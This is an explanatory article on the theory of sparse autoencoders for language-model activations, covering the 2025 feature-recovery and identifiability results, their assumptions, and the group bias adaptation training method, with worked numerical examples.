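# Provable feature recovery by sparse autoencoders: the 2025 results and their bearing on language models

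## What does it mean for a sparse autoencoder to recover a feature?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can understand. It takes a list of numbers that the language model computed while reading text and rebuilds the list by adding up a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry stands for one concept. Early work on small models found entries that responded to DNA sequences and legal terminology, and by 2024 research groups had trained sparse autoencoders on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

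It is harder to say whether the entries are the right ones. Two papers from June 2025 address this question mathematically. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) proved that one training procedure finds the correct entries when the data meet certain conditions. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyzed the solutions to the ordinary training objective and concluded that they generally fall short of recovering the correct entries. Both results assume a model of how the language model's activations are generated, because "correct" has no definition without one.

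### Activation vectors, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At any one layer, the model represents a token as a list of d numbers, called the activation vector, which is the sparse autoencoder's input. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Chen and colleagues use for most of their tests, d is 1,536.

The motivating example is a sentence about a detective who finds a muddy footprint near a broken window. To predict what comes next, the model needs both clues in one activation vector. In the simplest picture, that vector is the sum of an amount h₁ of a direction for "muddy footprint", an amount h₂ of a direction for "broken window", and whatever else matters. The amounts are assumed never to be negative, on the reasoning that the opposite of a direction would represent a contradictory concept.

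The word "feature" is hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried three definitions without committing to any: an arbitrary function of the input, a property that humans can understand, or a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. The two 2025 papers instead assume that sparse mixtures of n unknown directions generate the activation vectors, and they define a feature as one of those directions. Both papers call the features "monosemantic", meaning that each stands for one concept, but the mathematics does not refer to concepts.

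Both papers also take n to be larger than d, which is called superposition. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but Elhage and colleagues note that the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. A network can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions, though with some interference, meaning that one feature's presence looks like a faint presence of others. Sparsity limits this interference because features that are rarely present are rarely present together. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, it stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

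### The model X = HV

Stack the activation vectors of N tokens as the rows of a matrix X. Stack the n feature directions as the rows of a second matrix V, the feature matrix. A third matrix H, the coefficient matrix, records how much of each feature each token contains; its entries are never negative, and no row has more than s nonzero ones. Then

X = HV.

The researcher sees X and wants V, without knowing H.

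Two dimensions are enough to show the difficulty. Take three features, v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and a token that contains 0.5 of the first and 1.0 of the third. Its row of H is (0.5, 0, 1.0), and its activation vector is

x = 0.5 · (1, 0) + 1.0 · (0.6, 0.8) = (1.1, 0.8).

But (1.1, 0.8) is also 1.1 of v₁ plus 0.8 of v₂. This explanation is false, but it uses two features with positive coefficients, just as the true one does, so one data point isn't enough to tell them apart. Many data points might be, because tokens that contain v₃ alone would cluster along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and chance mixtures of v₁ and v₂ would not. How well this works depends on conditions on H and V. Even in the best case, we can recover only the set of feature directions, because the features have no particular order, and doubling a feature's length while halving its coefficients doesn't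 change X.

The problem predates language models. It is known as sparse dictionary learning and goes back to Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who learned a sparse code for natural images in 1996. In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) split it into two questions that are still useful. The first is whether the data determine the factors, up to order and scale. The second is whether, if they do, an efficient algorithm can find them. They answered yes to both for a random sparse coefficient matrix, and gave what they believed to be the first efficient algorithm with a recovery guarantee. However, their proof requires exactly as many features as dimensions, so it doesn't apply to superposition.

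### How the autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has M hidden units. The 2025 papers call them neurons; "latents" is the more common word and avoids confusion with the neurons of the language model. M is the width, and it is normally much larger than d. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, the output for an input x is

f(x) = Σ a_m w_m φ(w_m·(x − b_pre) + b_m) + b_pre,

where the sum runs over the M latents. The pre-bias b_pre is a vector that centres the data: the formula subtracts it at the start and adds it back at the end. Each latent has a weight vector w_m, and the dot product w_m·(x − b_pre) measures how much of that direction the input contains. The latent then adds its own bias b_m, a single number, and applies the activation function φ. This much is the encoder. The decoder multiplies the result by an output scale a_m, uses it to weight the same vector w_m, and sums over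 latents.

A sparse autoencoder has tied weights when each latent uses the same vector for encoding and decoding. Many sparse autoencoders use separate vectors, but tying makes it clear which vector to compare with a feature, because each latent has only one.

The usual φ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With ReLU, a negative bias acts as a threshold, and lowering the bias makes the latent fire on fewer inputs. The procedure of Chen and colleagues adjusts this bias directly. But a negative bias also reduces every activation that remains positive. To avoid this, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) replaced ReLU with JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a threshold and leaves values above it unchanged.

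Suppose an autoencoder for the two-dimensional example already has the correct directions, one latent per feature, with no pre-bias. For the token x = (1.1, 0.8) its latents give:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True coefficient | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| ReLU, bias 0 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| ReLU, bias −0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.3 |

With zero bias, latent 2 fires because of interference, although its feature is absent. A bias of −0.9 stops it from firing. An output scale of 2.5 then turns the remaining activations, 0.2 and 0.4, into the true coefficients, so the reconstruction is perfect. But the same bias and scale do badly on a token that contains only v₁, where latent 1 contributes 0.25 instead of 1. Training therefore has to find a bias and scale that compromise across all the data.

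### Two ways to enforce sparsity

Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the reconstruction loss, ½‖f(x) − x‖². When there are more latents than dimensions, this loss alone doesn't determine a unique solution, so most methods also encourage only a few latents to be active on each input. The average number of active latents per input is called L0.

The older method adds an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the latents' activations. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but a count gives no gradient to train on. The L1 penalty reduces the size of the activations as well as the number of active latents, an effect called shrinkage that later methods try to avoid. Suppose a feature is present in amount h and only one latent, with a unit weight vector and output scale 1, represents it. Training picks the activation z that minimises ½(h − z)² + λz. The minimum is at z = h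 − λ, so the activation is too small by λ, and a feature weaker than λ disappears.

Makhzani and Frey introduced TopK in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied it to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). TopK drops the penalty. It keeps the K largest activations on each input, sets the rest to zero and trains on reconstruction alone, so the user sets L0 by choosing K. The drawback is that K is the same for every input. In the example, K = 2 correctly keeps latents 1 and 3 for the token above. But on a token that contains only v₃, the three dot products are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, so K = 2 also keeps latent 2, whose feature is absent.

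### Reconstruction, interpretability and recovery

People make three claims about sparse autoencoders that are easy to confuse. The first is that the autoencoder reconstructs its input accurately. The second is that its latents look interpretable, in that someone who reads the texts on which a latent fires can say what they have in common. The third and strongest is that the autoencoder recovers features, meaning that its latents are the features that generated the data.

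Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors agree. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In Chen and colleagues' theorem, an autoencoder recovers the features if every feature has at least one latent whose cosine similarity with it is at least 1 − o(1), where o(1) is an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows.

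An autoencoder can reconstruct every token perfectly and still fail this test. In the three-feature example, suppose the autoencoder has just two latents, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with zero biases and output scales of 1. Every token in the example has two nonnegative coordinates, so the reconstruction is exact, with at most two latents active. But neither latent points along v₃, and the closest has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it. The only sign of the missing feature is that tokens containing v₃ alone activate two latents, when one latent along v₃ would be enough.

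The latents might well look interpretable too. If v₂ meant "window" and v₃ meant "broken window", the second latent would fire on both, and a reader would label it "windows" without noticing a problem. Automated scoring would also miss that the latent responds to two features, because the label "windows" would predict its activations very well. In the version that Cui and colleagues use, one language model describes the texts that most activate a latent, a second uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it, and the score is the second model's accuracy.

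On synthetic data, the experimenter generates V and H and so can measure recovery directly. The feature recovery rate is the share of true features whose cosine similarity with some latent is above a set threshold. A recovery rate means little without its threshold, because the rate can depend heavily on it. The two-latent autoencoder just described scores 100% at 0.8 but two thirds at 0.9. Chen and colleagues propose setting the threshold from the data. They count a feature as recovered only if the angle between it and some latent is at most a third of the smallest angle between any two features, so that no latent can count for two. In the example, this gives a threshold of about 0.98. They also report results at fixed thresholds. In one test with 128 features in 42 dimensions, a TopK autoencoder with K = 30 recovered 98.4% of the features at 0.8 and 24.2% at 0.9.

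The gap between reconstruction and recovery also appears in larger examples. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct width and L0. With all features equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance, but one of those three, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine similarity above 0.8. Plain TopK recovered 99.9% in the same test, so it was possible to recover the features. On real activations from language models, they compared trained autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed some of the weights at random values or kept them close to those values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones.

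Nobody knows V for a language model, so nobody can compute a feature recovery rate for one. Chen and colleagues use the measure only on synthetic data, and on Qwen they rely on indirect signs such as agreement between training runs. The measure is also limited by its definition. Under the definition, every feature must have a matching latent, but the other latents can be anything. In the test with 128 features, the autoencoder had 8,192 latents. A perfect score requires only 128 of them to be right, and someone working with a real model would still have to find out which ones.

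### The two papers and their standards

Both papers changed their titles before they were published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The June 2025 version by Chen and colleagues had the subtitle "Provable Feature Recovery via Sparse Autoencoders", and the ICLR version replaces "Provable" with "Theory-Grounded". The recovery theorem is still in the paper, and the abstract still mentions proof. The new word is arguably more accurate, because the theorem covers a simplified form of the procedure that the group runs on language models. The revision also focuses on the relation between firing rates and feature frequencies, extends the tests from models with 1.5 billion parameters to models with 2 billion, and omits a section on when the features are unique.

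Cui and colleagues changed their abstract more. In the first version, dated 19 June 2025 and titled *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*, they announced necessary and sufficient conditions for an autoencoder to learn the true features. In the conference version, they dropped that phrase and led with the finding that sparse autoencoders generally do not fully recover the features unless the features are extremely sparse.

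The two groups reach different conclusions, "provably recovers" and "generally fails to recover", partly because they train differently and partly because they mean different things by recovery. Chen and colleagues require the latents to match the features' directions. Cui and colleagues require the latents' activations to equal the true coefficients on every input, apart from reordering and spare latents that stay at zero. Their autoencoder also has no biases to adjust. In the ReLU row with zero bias in the table above, all three latents point exactly along their features, which is full recovery by Chen and colleagues' definition. It is a failure by Cui and colleagues' definition, because the activations are 1.1, 0.8 and 1.3 where the coefficients are 0.5, 0 and 1.0.

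## What must be assumed about the data for the features to be unique?

Both definitions of recovery make sense only if the data determine a single feature matrix V. The equation X = HV alone does not determine V, because it has infinitely many solutions. Chen and colleagues trace these to three ambiguities: reordering, rescaling and splitting.

### Three ways to rewrite the same data

Take two features in three dimensions, v₁ = (1, 1, 0) for "muddy footprint" and v₂ = (0, 0, 1) for "broken window". A token with coefficients 2 and 3 has the activation vector

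2 · (1, 1, 0) + 3 · (0, 0, 1) = (2, 2, 3).

Swapping the two terms or writing the first as 1 · (2, 2, 0) doesn't matter, because the vector and the directions stay the same.

Splitting does matter. Replace v₁ with two features, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and give each of them the coefficient that v₁ had:

2 · (1, 0, 0) + 2 · (0, 1, 0) + 3 · (0, 0, 1) = (2, 2, 3).

This works for every token, so the rival dictionary of three features reproduces X exactly. But none of its features points along v₁, and the closest two have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with it. Those two could even have sensible names, "muddy" and "footprint", and X gives no way to tell whether there is one concept or two.

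A feature can also be split into copies that are used for different tokens. If the dictionary contains v₂ twice, one copy can be used for half of the tokens that contain a broken window and the other for the rest, and X still doesn't change. Chen and colleagues connect the splitting ambiguity with an effect that Anthropic researchers reported in 2023, and they note that it is especially pronounced in wide autoencoders.

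### The decomposable-data conditions

Chen and colleagues call a data set decomposable if at least one factorisation X = HV meets the conditions below. The row of H for token t is hₜ, and the column for feature i is cᵢ. For a vector, ‖·‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries, ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and ‖·‖₂ is the Euclidean length. Nᵢ is the number of tokens that contain feature i, and Nᵢⱼ is the number that contain both i and j. A quantity is Θ(1) if it stays between two fixed positive numbers as n grows.

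| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Nonnegativity | H ≥ 0 | No token contains a negative amount of a feature |
| Normalisation | ‖hₜ‖₂ = 1 and ‖vᵢ‖₂ = Θ(√d) | Each token's squared coefficients sum to 1, and all features have comparable lengths |
| Constant sparsity | max ‖hₜ‖₀ = s = Θ(1) | No token contains more than s features, and s doesn't grow with n |
| Non-degeneracy | ‖cᵢ‖₁ / ‖cᵢ‖₀ = Θ(1) | Where a feature is present, its average coefficient is not tiny |
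| Low co-occurrence | ρ₂ = max Nᵢⱼ / Nᵢ ≪ 1/√n | Only a small share of a feature's tokens contain any other given feature |
| Incoherence | cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) = o(1) for i ≠ j | Any two features are nearly perpendicular |

Without nonnegative coefficients, the sign of a feature is arbitrary, because 2v = (−2)(−v). Normalising the features fixes their scale. Otherwise, we could multiply a feature by a million and divide its coefficients by a million without changing the data, so conditions on the size of the coefficients would be meaningless.

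The sparsity assumption rules out treating the coordinate axes as the features. Any d-dimensional activation vector is a nonnegative combination of 2d directions, the positive and negative directions along each axis, but it can need up to d of them at once. These directions fit every possible data set perfectly, so their fit is no evidence that they are the true features. The non-degeneracy assumption is needed because a feature with coefficients around 0.001 would be lost in the interference from the others.

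If "muddy" and "footprint" always appear together in equal amounts, only their sum affects X, and no method can separate them. The low co-occurrence condition excludes this case, but it is much stricter than it would need to be for that alone. With 10,000 features, 1/√n is 0.01, so any other single feature, such as "rain", must appear in well below 1% of the tokens that contain "window". In Chen and colleagues' simulations, recovery drops sharply near this threshold, which suggests that it matters in practice too.

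Without incoherence, one token can have two equally sparse explanations, as (1.1, 0.8) did in the two-dimensional example. Incoherence also excludes a trivial dictionary in which every token is its own feature. That dictionary fits the data exactly, uses one feature per token and never uses two features together. It is excluded because tokens that share a true feature point in similar directions, and incoherence requires features to be nearly perpendicular.

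The two kinds of splitting break different conditions. "Muddy" and "footprint" violate low co-occurrence because they always occur together. The two copies of "broken window" never occur together, but they violate incoherence because they are parallel.

### ε-identifiability

To say that V is unique up to these ambiguities, Chen and colleagues compare it with every rival in some class C of factorisations. A pair (H, V) in C is ε-identifiable within C if the following holds for every other pair (H′, V′) in C with H′V′ = HV, whatever its number of features n′. There must be a permutation matrix Q and a nonnegative block-diagonal matrix Ω such that

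1 − cos(vᵢ, row i of ΩQV′) ≤ ε for every feature i.

Q reorders the rival's features. Ω is an n × n′ matrix in which each row is zero outside its own block of columns. Multiplying by Ω therefore splits the reordered features into n groups and takes a nonnegative weighted sum of each group, which gives one vector to compare with each vᵢ.

In the footprint example, suppose the rival's features are, in order, (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). Q swaps the last two. Ω has the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the first row adds the two pieces of v₁ back together and the second returns v₂. The match is exact, so ε is 0.

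So a rival dictionary can split features and still agree with V. It cannot merge two features, or share one piece between them, because each rival feature belongs to only one block. So n′ is at least n, and the definition always selects the coarsest dictionary in the class. Chen and colleagues describe this as the minimal set, without redundant features. This choice is reasonable, but it is only a convention. If a language model stored "muddy" and "footprint" separately and always used them together, the definition would count "muddy footprint" as the true feature.

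The definition compares only V with V′, not the coefficients. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, any sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data just as accurately but activates different latents on some inputs. Agreement on the dictionary therefore doesn't always determine which features a given token contains.

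### The theorem and why it holds

In Theorem 5.3, C is the class of all factorisations that meet the conditions in the table, with any number of features. If X is decomposable, then some pair (H, V) is ε-identifiable within C, with ε = o(1). This means that all the factorisations that meet the conditions have nearly the same feature directions, and the differences between them tend to zero as n grows.

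The proof averages the activation vectors of all the tokens that contain feature i. Feature i is in every one of them, so it keeps its strength in the average, while each other feature is in only a few and contributes little. In a simple example, each token contains v₁ and one companion feature, all coefficients are 0.71, and the features are perpendicular and equally long. If ten tokens have ten different companions, their average has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with v₁. With 100 tokens and 100 different companions, it is 0.995. But if the companion is always the same feature, the similarity stays at 0.71, however many tokens there are.

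In matrix form, the averaging is a matrix A with one row per feature. The entry for feature i and token t is 1/Nᵢ if the token contains the feature, and 0 otherwise. Applying it to the data gives

AX = (AH)V.

The diagonal entries of AH are the features' average coefficients, and non-degeneracy keeps them away from zero. The off-diagonal entries are at most ρ₂, because no coefficient is larger than 1. Each row has n − 1 of them, so their squares sum to less than nρ₂². The threshold ρ₂ ≪ 1/√n comes from requiring this sum to vanish, which makes AH nearly diagonal. In this sense H is approximately pseudo-invertible, and AX returns V up to scale and an error that incoherence keeps small.

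Since X also equals H′V′ (up to bounded scale factors, which the proof handles separately), the same averages are nonnegative mixtures of the rival features. The rival features are nearly perpendicular to one another, and so are the averages for any two different true features, so the two averages' lists of mixing weights must have a dot product near zero. Because no weight is negative, the terms of that dot product can't cancel, and the two lists can't both have a large entry in the same place. Each rival feature therefore contributes substantially to at most one true feature. Dropping the small weights leaves each vᵢ close to a mixture of its own separate group of rival features, as the definition requires.

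This argument shows that the answer is unique but gives no way to find it, because building A requires already knowing which tokens contain which features.

The argument also implies that the two dictionaries have the same size and match one to one, which the theorem does not state. The rival meets the same conditions as the original, so the two can exchange roles, which gives n ≥ n′ as well as n′ ≥ n. Splitting therefore never occurs inside the class C, even though the definition allows it. Splitting requires a rival that breaks low co-occurrence, as "muddy" and "footprint" do. The proof never uses low co-occurrence for the rival, so it covers this case too.

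### The rivals that remain

The theorem compares V only with dictionaries that meet every condition. The 2d coordinate directions and the dictionary with one feature per token both reproduce X exactly, but they are outside C, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer V to them. This limitation may seem minor, since few people would want either as an account of a language model.

Hierarchical descriptions are harder to dismiss. Cui and colleagues give the example of a general feature "blue", which is a positive combination of "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle". Suppose a text mentions circles, squares and triangles, each equally often in blue and in red. Suppose also that the direction for each coloured shape is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, and that all the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and equally long. One dictionary for these data has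 six specific features, one for each coloured shape, and uses one per token. It violates the incoherence assumption because "blue circle" and "blue square" have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Another dictionary has five general features, two colours and three shapes, which are all perpendicular. It violates the low co-occurrence assumption because half of the tokens that contain "circle" also contain "blue". Both dictionaries describe the data exactly and sparsely, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

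### Earlier uniqueness results

Chen and colleagues claim two main advances over earlier work. Their theorem assumes no randomness in H or V, whereas Spielman and colleagues, for example, drew H at random. It also does not require n to be known, while all the earlier results in the paper's comparison do.

Their comparison omits *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016), which had already made some progress in both directions. It proves a uniqueness theorem that does not assume random coefficients and allows a rival dictionary to be somewhat too large. The rival must be equally sparse and within a size limit, but it need not be incoherent or meet any other condition. The size limit excludes the dictionary with one feature per data point.

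One of their constructions arranges 100 features in a ten-by-ten grid, and each token contains the ten features of one row or one column. The features of a row often occur together, but no two of them always do, because each also belongs to a different column. If rows and columns are equally common, the co-occurrence ρ₂ is 0.5, but Chen and colleagues need it to be far below 0.1. Provided that different mixtures of these sets give different activation vectors, any rival with 105 features must still contain at least 95 of the true ones.

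For this grid, Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem requires more than 150 trillion tokens for each row and each column, and the coefficients must vary enough from token to token that any ten of them are linearly independent. Chen and colleagues state only one minimum, that N must be at least n, and their theorem also applies when all coefficients are equal. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem excludes many more rivals, but no one could meet its data requirements in a case like this.

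Chen and colleagues keep the decomposable-data conditions as a definition in an appendix to the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, but the table of contents lists no identifiability theorem. There they mention only reordering and rescaling as ambiguities, though they still describe identifiability as a prerequisite for any recovery guarantee.

### Do language-model activations meet the conditions?

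Nobody has shown that language model activations meet these conditions, and nobody can check directly because H and V are unknown. Terms such as Θ(1) and o(1) also describe what happens as n grows, so a single model with a fixed number of dimensions cannot strictly satisfy or violate them. For such a model, one can only ask whether the quantities are small enough to keep the proof's error terms small.

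The proof may require more sparsity than language models have. Chen and colleagues use s = 3 in most of their synthetic data. When they trained an autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, an average of 309 latents were active on each input. That number depends on the training settings and doesn't measure s, but if s were anywhere near 309, the proof would guarantee nothing. It bounds interference by s times the largest cosine similarity between two features, and that product has to be well below 1. Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, and 309 × 0.02 is about 6. This is a worst-case bound, and interference from many features largely cancels, so the features might be unique even though the theorem wouldn't establish it.

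The number of features may also depend on how much text came before. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activation vectors at each position in a text, as an approximation to the number of concepts needed to explain them. It rose steadily with position in two language models but stayed almost flat in an artificial signal whose statistics did not change over time. This is a direct problem for TopK, which keeps the same number of latents at every position. It is less of a problem for Chen and colleagues' condition, because their s is only the maximum number of features in a token, but it suggests that s has to be large enough for tokens late in a long text. The evidence is indirect, because intrinsic dimension describes the whole set of activation vectors at a position, not the features in any one vector.

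Nonnegativity can also be disputed. *AbsTopK* (2025) argues that many concepts come in opposed pairs, such as male and female, and that a single direction with positive and negative coefficients would represent such a pair naturally. This reverses the argument for nonnegativity that opposite directions represent contradictory concepts. The decomposable-data conditions rule out both ways of representing the pair. A single signed feature violates nonnegativity, and two opposite features have a cosine similarity of −1, which violates incoherence.

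The experimental evidence on this point is mixed. Nelson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, with and without negative activations. When negative activations were allowed, two training runs shared more of the latents they activated on the same input (an overlap of 63%, up from 40%), but reconstruction was slightly worse. This is some evidence that the activations contain two-way directions, but it doesn't show that those directions correspond to opposed concepts. In a blinded audit in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a judge could rarely name opposite meanings for the two sides of a latent, even though interventions on the two sides had opposite effects.

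*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls high coherence "likely unavoidable" in large language models because their features are correlated and their internal structure is complicated. Nelson and colleagues measured how far groups of latents that respond to the same input are from being perpendicular, with 0 meaning exactly perpendicular. A TopK autoencoder scored 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.10 on synthetic data with random features and the same dimensions. By their formula, these scores correspond to typical cosine similarities of about 0.05 and 0.035, so the learned latents are not much more alike than random directions. This suggests lower coherence than the review describes, but the scores are averages over learned latents, and the theorem needs a bound on the most similar pair of true features.

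Some researchers have tried to make the condition true instead of testing it. In work the review describes, they fine-tune a language model together with its sparse autoencoder while pushing the decoder's directions to be perpendicular. This makes the features easier to identify, but they are the features of the fine-tuned model, which may differ from those of the original.

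## How does group bias adaptation train a sparse autoencoder?

Even if the data determine the feature directions, an autoencoder still has to find them. Chen and colleagues propose a training procedure called group bias adaptation (GBA). A latent that has learned a feature should fire exactly when that feature is present, so its firing rate should equal the feature's frequency. GBA therefore divides the latents into groups, gives each group a target firing rate, and adjusts each latent's bias during training to control how often it fires. With only one group, the procedure is called bias adaptation (BA).

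The bias has to prevent latents from firing too often or not at all. A latent that fires on most inputs can't specialise in one feature, and one that never fires, called a dead latent, receives no gradient, so its weights stop changing and it can stay inactive for the rest of training.

### The training loop

The user first splits the M latents into G groups of equal size. All biases start at zero. Each training step then goes as follows:

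1. Draw a batch of activation vectors and divide each one by its length, so that all of them have length 1.
2. Compute every latent's pre-activation, y_m = w_m·(x − b_pre) + b_m, on every token in the batch. The latent fires where y_m is positive.
3. Reconstruct the batch and compute the reconstruction loss, with no sparsity penalty.
4. Update the weight vectors, output scales and pre-bias with AdamW, a standard gradient-based optimiser, but leave the biases as they are.
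5. Add the pre-activations to a buffer.

Step 4 excludes the biases because the reconstruction loss doesn't reward sparsity. Extra active latents usually improve the reconstruction, so this loss wouldn't keep the biases low.

Once the buffer is full, the procedure computes two numbers for each latent. The firing rate p̂_m is the share of tokens in the buffer on which the latent fired, and r_m is its largest pre-activation in the buffer, or zero if none was positive. It then uses these numbers to adjust the biases, empties the buffer and goes back to step 1.

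Training only needs to keep a running count and a running maximum for each latent in memory, not the whole buffer. For 66,000 latents and 40,000 tokens, that is 132,000 numbers instead of 2.6 billion.

In the June 2025 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues give these default settings for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Learning rate and weight decay | 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² |
| Batch size | 8,192 tokens |
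| Buffer size B | 40,000 tokens |
| Number of groups G | 10 |
| Target firing rates | 0.1 down to 0.001 |
| Step sizes γ₋ and γ₊ for the bias | 0.01 each |
| Threshold ε for a silent latent | 10⁻⁶ |
| Allowed range for the bias | −1 to 0 |

These settings don't fully match the paper's text. Chen and colleagues write that they adjust the biases once every 50 gradient steps, but a buffer of 40,000 tokens fills after five batches of 8,192.

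### The two bias rules

Take a latent m in a group with target p_g. If it fires too often (p̂_m > p_g), its bias goes down:

b_m ← max(b_m − γ₋ r_m, −1).

If it almost never fires (p̂_m < ε), its bias goes up:

b_m ← min(b_m + γ₊ r̄_g, 0).

Here r̄_g is the average of r_m over the group's latents that fired at least once. The max and the min keep the bias between −1 and 0.

Suppose a latent has a target of 6% and fires on 3,200 of the 40,000 tokens, which is 8%. Its bias is −0.10 and its largest dot product with an input is 0.50, so r_m is 0.40. The new bias is

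−0.10 − 0.01 × 0.40 = −0.104.

Tokens whose dot product is between 0.100 and 0.104 no longer activate the latent. Subtracting all of r_m would have lowered the bias to −0.50, and no token in the buffer would have activated the latent, so each update subtracts only one hundredth of r_m.

Now suppose another latent has a bias of −0.30 and a largest dot product of 0.25. Its pre-activation never gets above −0.05, so it never fires and its r_m is zero. This is why the second rule uses the group's average: the latent's own r_m would leave the bias where it is. If the average is 0.40, the new bias is

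−0.30 + 0.01 × 0.40 = −0.296.

If its weights and the group's average stay the same, the latent fires again after 13 such updates.

With a buffer of 40,000 tokens, the second rule applies only to latents that did not fire at all. A latent that fires on a single token has a rate of 1 in 40,000, or 0.000025, which is 25 times ε and therefore above the threshold.

### A ceiling, not a set point

Neither rule applies to a latent whose firing rate is between ε and its target. For example, a latent with a target of 10% that fires on 0.5% of tokens keeps its bias. The target is therefore an upper limit on the firing rate, and the method doesn't push lower rates up to it.

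On their project page, Chen and colleagues say that a latent that fires less often than its target gets a higher bias. The algorithm in both versions of the paper does not do this, and the published rule seems better. If a latent has learned a feature that occurs in 0.5% of tokens, forcing it to fire on 10% of tokens would make it fire on many that don't contain the feature.

The target still strongly influences the firing rate early in training, because latents approach it from above. A latent with random weights and zero bias has a positive pre-activation on about half of all inputs, more than any default target. The first rule therefore lowers nearly all the biases at the start, and stops lowering each one when its latent's firing rate reaches the target. As a rough guide, if a latent's dot products follow a bell curve and its weights don't change, it takes about 35 updates to bring the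 rate down to 10% and about 130 to bring it down to 0.1%. Even with 50 gradient steps between updates, 130 updates take only 6,500 of the roughly 98,000 steps in a full run. After that, the rate can fall further below the target as the weights change, and GBA doesn't raise it again unless the latent goes silent.

### The limits on the bias

If the bias can't exceed zero and there is no pre-bias, a latent can fire only on inputs that point at least slightly in the direction of its weight vector. A positive bias would also let it fire on inputs that point slightly the other way.

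The lower limit of −1 interrupts a feedback loop that Chen and colleagues noticed in their experiments. The loop begins when the pre-bias drifts away from zero. The dot product in the pre-activation has two parts,

w·(x − b_pre) = w·x − w·b_pre,

and the second part is the same for every token. Some latents develop weights that point against the pre-bias, which compensates for the drift and makes this constant positive. If b_pre has length 0.4 and w is a unit vector in the opposite direction, the constant adds 0.4 to every pre-activation, and the latent fires on nearly everything.

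GBA then lowers the latent's bias, which weakens its contribution to the reconstruction. Gradient training restores the contribution by making w longer. But a longer w makes the dot products larger, so the latent fires too often again and GBA lowers its bias again. The cycle stops when the bias reaches −1, the lowest value allowed. Chen and colleagues report that this limit made training much more stable.

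The lower limit on the bias also lets some latents fire more often than their target. Suppose a feature occurs in 20% of tokens, and a latent in the group with the highest target, 10%, has learned it. The first rule lowers the latent's bias at every update, but if the bias reaches −1 while the latent still fires on all of these tokens, the latent will keep firing on 20% of tokens. Chen and colleagues rely on this for the few features that are more common than the highest target, instead of giving them a separate group. In an autoencoder trained on Qwen, they found several latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

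However, the limit protects a very common feature only if the latent's weight vector has grown long enough, or if the pre-bias compensates for a shorter one. If the pre-bias is zero and the weight vector has length 1, its dot product with a normalised input can't exceed 1, so a bias of −1 stops the latent from ever firing. If the weight vector instead has length 3 and a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the input, the dot product is 1.5 and the latent still fires. When the limit doesn't protect the feature, the first rule keeps lowering the bias until the latent fails to fire on about half of the tokens that contain the feature.

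### How the targets are spaced

The targets form a geometric sequence, in which each is the same fraction of the one before. With ten groups there are nine steps from 0.1 to 0.001, so the fraction is 0.01 to the power 1/9, or about 0.6. The targets are

10%, 5.99%, 3.59%, 2.15%, 1.29%, 0.77%, 0.46%, 0.28%, 0.17% and 0.1%.

In a buffer of 40,000 tokens, a latent in the first group can fire on up to 4,000 tokens before its bias goes down, and a latent in the last group can fire on up to 40.

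Chen and colleagues chose this spacing mainly because, in their theory, a latent can learn a feature if its firing rate is within some factor of the feature's frequency, so the ratio between neighbouring targets matters, not the difference. With the ten targets above, any frequency between 0.1% and 10% has a target at or above it that is at most 1.67 times as high. With ten evenly spaced targets, the two lowest would be 0.1% and 1.2%, and the next target above a feature that occurs in 0.2% of tokens would be six times its frequency. Even spacing would need about 150 groups to keep every ratio below 1.67.

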